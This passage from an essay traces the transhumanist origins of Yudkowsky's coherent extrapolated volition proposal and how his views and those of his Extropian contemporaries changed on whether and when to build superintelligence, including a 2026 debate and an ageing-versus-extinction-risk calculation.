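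The transhumanist origins of coherent extrapolated volition are weaker evidence about it because transhumanists also proposed very different plans. Hughes wanted elections, while Hibbard and Goertzel, whose circle overlapped with Yudkowsky's, preferred AIs guided by how people feel or what they currently believe. We could not have predicted which of these plans someone favoured just from knowing that he was a transhumanist.

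The argument from ancestry can also be applied to the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, traces the critics' talk of millenarianism to theological and political debates of the early and middle twentieth century. If that history is correct, it explains where Gebru and Torres got their vocabulary, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken. Yudkowsky's years on the Extropians list likewise don't show that he is mistaken.

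### What the participants came to believe

Yudkowsky continued to support enhancement. In a 2007 essay, he called transhumanism a simplified form of humanism. He argued that if saving the life of a child or a healthy adult is good, there is no reason it should stop being good at some particular age. He also argued that if we would protect a child from losing ten IQ points, we should be glad to give ten points to a child who could use them. This is a good argument for offering enhancement, but it does not give anyone the authority to impose it.

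He kept this view separate from the AI's goal. In his 2008 essay *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that "the good guys" do not build an AI that values whatever its programmers happen to like, such as libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. He called this the first, middle and last thing he says about Friendly AI, and referred readers to the 2004 text.

In essays from January 2009, Yudkowsky warned against hasty changes to human minds. Evolution has adjusted the parts of the brain to one another, so an apparently simple improvement could drive a person mad or destroy something they value. His warning about real people applies equally to the AI's models of them. If extra neurons could make the real Fred insane, they could do the same to the extrapolated Fred, whose advice the AI would then follow.

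Yudkowsky's views on building a superintelligence changed much more. In 2004 he offered people who doubted his forecast no way to stop him. In a 2008 passage that Hughes quotes, he wrote that it would be vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to bring about a global political change. By 2025 he was asking for such a change. He and Soares argued in their book that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die. They asked the public to stop everyone from building one, and told readers that "Humanity could still decide not to build it".

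Yudkowsky has not rejected superintelligence permanently. Torres found a footnote in a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) which says that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic" and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do so safely. Torres considers it dishonest to leave this out of the book. Readers would have learned something from it, but a writer who wants to stop a dangerous project today doesn't have to explain what he might build in a century. Torres and Yudkowsky both want to stop the development of superintelligence for now. Torres would make the ban permanent, partly out of doubt that anyone can keep control of a system that is always rewriting itself.

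Some of Yudkowsky's old friends from the Extropians list disagree with him about AGI. He debated Max More, Vita-More and the futurist Anders Sandberg online in January 2026. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports the discussion, and its writer admits to being firmly pro-AI. Max More stressed the danger of not using AGI, arguing that everyone now alive is dying of old age and AGI could help. Other participants wanted several layers of imperfect safeguards, while Yudkowsky demanded perfect safety. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He was also sceptical that people could keep up with AI by enhancing their brains or merging with it.

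More and Yudkowsky disagree partly about how likely a superintelligence is to kill everyone. An AI that worked out what they would think if they knew more might settle that question, but they could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to delay building a superintelligence. Suppose ageing kills about 100,000 people a day and a superintelligence could end ageing at once. About 1.1 billion people would then die during a thirty-year delay, equal to roughly 13 per cent of the 8.2 billion now alive. Someone who cares only about people now living should accept the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 13 percentage points. Someone who also cares about the octillions who might live later should accept it even if it lowers that risk by only a tiny fraction of a point.

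Vita-More made a similar observation about the four of them, all transhumanists who once shared a mailing list. "We're all good people. We've known each other for decades," she said. "We're not aligned." If they can't agree on whether to build the machine, it is fair to doubt that humanity would agree on what to do with it. Yudkowsky could reply that their current views are only the starting point for extrapolation, which is meant to find what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

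By then he regarded Friendly AI as a failed project, because today's AI systems are "black boxes" whose workings even their makers can't inspect. He had already restricted the use of coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital presents it as something to do with an extremely advanced AGI only "if you're extremely confident of your ability to align it on complicated targets". LessWrong's wiki entry on the proposal, last edited in April 2026, introduces it in the past tense, as a term Yudkowsky developed while discussing Friendly AI. It also says the AI should act "in our best interests", which sounds more like Hughes's enlightened monarch than like anything Yudkowsky told Sutton in 2004.
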